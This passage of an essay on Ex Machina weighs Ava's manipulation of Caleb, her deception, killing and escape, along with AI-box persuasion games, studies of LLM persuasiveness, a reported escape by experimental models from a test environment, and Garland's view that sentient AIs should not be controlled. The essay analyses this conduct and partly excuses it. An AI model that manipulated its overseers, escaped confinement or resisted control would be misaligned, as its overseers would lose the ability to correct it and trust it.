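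Caleb risks his job and the anger of a violent employer, whereas Russell and McFadzean, as gatekeepers in the AI-box games, lost the cost of a meal. His decision is more serious than theirs, but it isn't evidence, because Garland wrote both sides of the conversation. The games, despite their faults, involved a real person who could have said no.

So *Ex Machina* shows how a machine might use someone who doesn't know he is a guard, but it is a poor illustration of the claim that an AI could persuade a guard who is determined to refuse. Caleb is comparable to a company's ordinary staff and the users of its products, who haven't been told to resist and may have come for companionship or help. This version of the warning is closer to Rubin's than to Yudkowsky's, and it doesn't require a superhuman AI.

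### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Researchers can now directly measure how persuasive machines are. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Some of the human and machine opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

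GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than human debaters without them in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. It also raised the odds that a participant would move towards its side by 81% compared with those debaters. GPT-4 without the facts did not do significantly better than the humans. These results don't establish that knowing the target made the difference for GPT-4, as it seems to for Ava. The main comparison was with human debaters, not with GPT-4 lacking the facts, and a significant result for only one version of GPT-4 doesn't mean the two versions differed significantly from each other.

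A much larger study suggests that tailoring matters less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covers three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions it received made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments had a much smaller effect, on average less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points.

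The team also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made, and found that the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. This gives reason to doubt that the most persuasive AI will be the one with the best honest reasons. It doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anyone, but people who change their minds because of false claims have still been misled.

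These results support the film's general warning but weaken part of its version of it. Nathan goes to great lengths to tailor Ava to Caleb, but on political questions a model can shift opinions without knowing much about the person it is talking to. If the same holds elsewhere, a persuasive AI doesn't need to be designed around one person and can influence many people at once. But shifting someone's answer on a scale is much easier than getting him to steal from his employer, and neither study tested days of growing attachment or asked people to make a serious sacrifice at the end. The models in both studies are also older than the ones people use now, and because special training mattered so much, the figures depend heavily on what developers choose to train for.

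A confined AI does not necessarily need a human accomplice to escape. According to *Agentene går ikke amok* (Berrefjord, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that experimental models had left a closed test environment and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems, by technical means rather than by persuading a guard.

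## Where the two readings part

People who side with Ava and people who fear her can agree about everything that happens in the film, but they disagree about whether she has an inner life, whether her captivity excuses what she does to Caleb, and whether the danger comes from her or from the man who built her.

### Ava's smile

Garland thinks the film shows that Ava is conscious. Just before she leaves the building, she crosses a room, looks over her shoulder and smiles. In the conversation with Fridman that AI Podcast Clips transcribed, he says the best sign of someone's interior state is a smile that nobody else sees, because the person is smiling for themselves. It bugged him slightly that nobody had noticed the smile in the years since the film came out. According to Bleeding Cool's *Ex Machina Director Shares His Take on the Film's Ending*, he also told Entertainment Weekly that the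 robot smiles when she is on her own, "so then, it must be conscious", though he chose not to emphasize it.

Garland also suspected that some viewers had seen an evil smile, as if Ava were gloating over the men she had fooled. But gloating is a feeling too, so a viewer who sees triumph on her face has already accepted that she is conscious and disagrees with Garland only about whether she is good. The alternative to both readings is that she smiles without feeling anything. Nathan trained Ava on faces and voices that he secretly collected through the world's phones, and a machine trained that way might smile when things go well whether or not it is pleased.

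Ava has a great deal to gain when she begs Caleb for help, but she is alone when she smiles, so she can't be trying to persuade anyone. That makes the smile better evidence than anything she does in the sessions. Still, Garland put the shot there for the audience. It is good evidence of what he meant Ava to be, but much weaker evidence that an unobserved smile would reveal a mind in a real machine.

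Garland himself gave the best reason for caution. When Fridman asked whether appearing conscious means being conscious, he said no, because people could build something that seemed conscious very convincingly while knowing it was not. He thought humans would be particularly bad judges, since they are "so quick to project sentience" into things that lack it. People can feel that a malfunctioning computer is being malevolent, and a viewer who sees joy in a brief smile may be making the same mistake.

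### The scene Garland cut

Garland filmed and then cut a scene showing how the world appears to Ava when she meets the helicopter pilot. In the finished film they talk at a distance, and viewers can't hear how she gets him to take her. In Den of Geek's *Ex Machina Had a Freaky Alternate Ending*, from April 2015, Vikander says the pilot had the scene's only line, and that from Ava's point of view his face moved but only "pulses and sounds" came out.

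Isaac had two interpretations of the cut scene. A viewer might think "Oh she was lying!", because Ava had chatted so naturally with Caleb but had never heard speech as he did. Or Ava might experience the world differently and still be conscious. The second interpretation is better, because human hearing also turns vibrations in the air into electrical signals, and a shot of those signals would look just as alien. Taken literally, a shot from Ava's point of view also implies that she has one, which a sceptic about her consciousness denies. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) uses the term "conscious exotica" for beings that are conscious but extremely unlike any animal on Earth. The Ava of the cut scene could be one of them.

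Garland explained the cut in 2020, in Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*. He had come to find the scene "a bit cute" and too leading. Many viewers already assumed that Ava was a cold, bad robot, and he thought the pulses would make them surer. He had also tried the shot with placeholder effects, and it didn't feel right. Garland was worried about how audiences would take the scene, and his reasons for cutting it don't imply that Ava hears the pilot normally. Viewers who warm to Ava are therefore watching a version that he edited partly to protect their sympathy.

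The science fiction novelist Peter Watts (2015), in *A Mirror*, wanted something like the missing pilot scene, in which Ava's human facade would have come off. He admired the film but complained that Ava, who had learned from the entire internet, should think differently from people and didn't seem to. To him she seemed no smarter than "your average sociopath". When a reader suggested that her mind is utterly alien behind the human body, Watts replied that anyone can claim this about any character unless the facade comes off at some point.

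### What the Garland test measures

Shanahan recalls on his web page *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind* that he named Caleb's task the "Garland test" in a 2016 essay, "Conscious Exotica". The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that the test measures only what it takes to persuade a human that a machine is conscious. He compares the feeling that an AI is conscious to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Caleb could likewise learn exactly how Ava works and still feel that she is conscious.

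In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Shanahan and two co-authors distinguish weak and strong versions of the Garland test. In the weak version, the judge knows that the machine is artificial but may not know how it works. In the strong version, the judge also has a reasonable technical understanding of it. They add an "anti-Garland test", in which the AI repeatedly says that it is not conscious, and passes if the user decides that it is conscious and lying. A machine could pass this test while describing itself honestly. They also cite a study in which children who learned that a robot lacked human psychological capacities trusted it less on some measures but felt just as close to it.

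Shanahan (2015) opens *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* with Nathan's line about the real test. He argues that people will have to meet a human-level AI before they can decide whether to treat it as conscious, and that they will work through their doubts by observing it and interacting with it. He follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking that words like "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe and share, so he doesn't think there is a further, hidden fact that a good enough encounter would miss. This seems to favour Caleb, although Shanahan has in mind getting to know the being thoroughly in a world that both inhabit. Caleb has only a few conversations through glass, with someone whose survival may depend on his verdict.

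Seth believes there is a fact about whether a machine is conscious, and that someone who meets the machine could get it wrong. He suspects that computers are not conscious. He points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive, and that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Simulating a brain may not produce feeling, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

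The usual reply is a thought experiment in which electronic parts gradually replace a person's neurons without changing the person's behaviour. It is hard to say at what point the person's experience would stop. Shanahan applies this to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose theory implies that a digital copy of a brain would not be conscious. If somebody secretly replaced Tononi's neurons this way, the digital Tononi would still insist that he was conscious, for the same reasons as before. Seth answers that a perfect replacement is impossible, because some neurons apparently fire to clear their own metabolic waste and silicon has no metabolism.

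Ava is an awkward case for both of them. Nathan tells Caleb that he gave up on circuitry and made her brain from a structured gel, so Seth's objections to digital computers may not apply to her, although she still isn't alive. Seth also allows that he could be wrong and that other technologies might produce consciousness. Viewers can take Garland's word that Ava is conscious because he invented her, but Caleb couldn't, and being deeply moved by her didn't show that she was.

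### What captivity excuses

If Garland is right that Ava is conscious, her captivity excuses much of what she does. But it does not equally excuse deceiving Caleb, killing Nathan and leaving Caleb locked in the house.

The excuse applies best to Ava's deception. She couldn't leave or refuse the test, and telling the truth might have got her killed. The excuse weakens a little once Caleb has promised to get her out. Even then, she had known him for less than a week, and he might have dropped the plan if she had told him she didn't want his company.

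Ava's killing of Nathan is close to ordinary self-defence. When he finds her in the corridor, he orders her back to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes, and he says yes. She attacks first, running at him, but the promise comes from a man who has dismantled her predecessors and means to erase her memories. By the time she stabs him, he has smashed her arm and struck Kyoko down. Kyoko has already wounded him, and perhaps Ava could get away without stabbing him, but he is still on his feet.

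Isaac's defence that Ava acted to survive fits the killing of Nathan well. But he also meant it to cover her treatment of Caleb, and when she leaves Caleb, Nathan is dead and nobody is trying to stop her. If she leaves him in order to survive, she must fear what he might do later.

She has some grounds for that fear. Caleb is the only person alive who knows what she is, and if he told Blue Book or the police, she could end up in another glass room. He also expects a life with her that she may not want, and she can't be sure how he would react if she refused. She doesn't owe him a romance. He had also been willing to lock Nathan in the house, though Nathan was the one holding her captive.

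But she also knows a lot in Caleb's favour. He has been lying to Nathan for her since the second day, and he reprogrammed the doors without any guarantee from her. She can read his face well enough to catch him lying about his favourite colour, so she could have asked whether he would keep her secret. She asks him to stay where he is, and he does. He might even have been useful, since the pilot was coming to collect him and she has to explain why she is there instead. Ava betrays Caleb and leaves him alive, but one reader who commented on Watts's review argued that a coldly rational machine would have kept such a loyal man as an asset or killed him to protect its secret.

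Roess (2016) makes a stronger version of this argument in *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review for the psychology journal *PsycCRITIQUES*. The review uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In simulations where players meet repeatedly, the strategies that usually win repay cooperation and sometimes forgive a betrayal. Roess concludes that an AI as capable as Ava would not "abandon its lone ally". This goes too far, because those results depend on the players meeting again. Ava can make sure that she never sees Caleb again, so if she is selfish, she might well leave him.

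The survival defence therefore gives Ava a reason to be wary of Caleb, and perhaps to travel without him, but not a good reason to leave him locked in a remote house where everyone else is dead. She had the helicopter and would have been far away before he could tell anyone, so leaving the door open would have added little risk. The film doesn't show what becomes of him, but nothing in it suggests that she expects anyone to let him out.

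Garland has also answered the complaint that Ava has no empathy. He told Den of Geek that he had never liked this interpretation, because a being can lack empathy for you without being incapable of it. He said Ava and Kyoko may feel it for each other. He is right that Caleb's fate doesn't prove Ava incapable of empathy, but the evidence that she cares about Kyoko is thin. Ava whispers to Kyoko shortly before Kyoko stabs Nathan, which could be solidarity or an attempt to recruit another helper.

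Watts thought Ava showed no empathy for fellow machines when she stripped an earlier robot for parts. He remembered the robot's eyes following her as she took its arm, but admitted he might have imagined it. Another reader objected that Nathan removes the mind from each old body before building the next model. If so, the robot in the cabinet had no mind for Ava to empathize with.

Even if Ava does feel for Kyoko, that does little to excuse how she treats Caleb. If she has the emotional life that Garland finds missing in HAL, and has spent her whole life in a locked room, she is well placed to understand what she does to Caleb by leaving him locked in. Her upbringing may lessen the blame, as it did for Garland's teenage mugger, but calling her escape fair is a stronger claim. Garland's defence rests on Ava being wrongly imprisoned, and by the end of the film Caleb is wrongly imprisoned too.

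### Whether the danger is Ava or Nathan

Like Rubin, Roess traces Ava's deceit to Nathan's test, which gave her no other way to survive. He adds that any AI able to pass the test will share Nathan's character, since Nathan too uses other people to get what he wants.

Roess also sees a danger in how Nathan picked Caleb. Nathan used innocent online behaviour to find an employee with a conscience who could be talked into taking a risk for someone else. People who worry about privacy usually think instead of embarrassing facts, such as a late-night meeting that phone records might reveal. A company with the kind of information Nathan had could manipulate people without building a robot.

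Watts also traces Ava's motive to the test. He dislikes stories that assume every self-aware machine must want to survive, and he credits Garland with avoiding that assumption, because Ava has to want freedom to pass the test. Yet he notes that the earlier robots, who smashed their limbs trying to get out, seem no less self-aware than she does. Isaac told SlashFilm that Nathan was surprised to discover that even a "low functioning" self-aware machine wants to leave.

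If Isaac is right, Nathan's test rewarded a particular way of escaping but didn't create the wish to escape. Ava got out by manipulating a visitor, while the robot who beat on the glass stayed inside. A kinder developer might avoid rewarding manipulation and still find that the machine wanted something nobody had planned. All of Nathan's robots were prisoners, and most prisoners want to leave, so the film doesn't show how likely that is.

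Isaac defends Ava but worries about how she might treat other people. He says people are selective in their empathy and can care about one person while thinking that another shouldn't be on Earth. He wonders whether Ava would be selective too, or would see people in general as "cattle to be killed". The film offers a little reassurance, since she seems to do the pilot no harm and goes to a busy intersection, as she told Caleb she wanted to. But Caleb had helped her and threatened her only because he knew what she was, and anyone in the city who finds out would pose the same threat.

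Ava is no less dangerous if Nathan is to blame. Watts points out that Nathan seems to have no plan for what to do if she gets out, even though her escape is the purpose of the exercise. Isaac's explanation is that Nathan expects the robot that escapes to kill him and sees himself as an instrument of the next stage of evolution. Garland disagrees and thinks Nathan would eventually have told the world about his work. Nathan is more to blame on Isaac's account than on Garland's, but on both he is dead and Ava is free.

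Garland accepts that AIs could be dangerous, but he told Scientific American that people shouldn't try to control sentient ones, because of the rights they would have. In January 2015 a group of AI scientists had signed a letter in which, as he recalled it, they promised to ensure that AIs do what we want. He could accept this only for machines that are not self-aware. So in his view, whether people may control a machine depends on whether it is conscious, even though a machine without consciousness could be just as dangerous.

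Seth agrees that conscious machines should arguably have rights, and for that reason thinks nobody should try to build one. Rights would make such machines harder to shut down, and the machines might suffer. He also warns against granting rights to machines that only seem conscious, and so needlessly giving up control over them. He expects people to make that mistake with AI more often than the mistake of denying rights to a machine that deserves them. Nathan had told Caleb not to be analytical about the decision, and Caleb had to risk one of these mistakes within a week.
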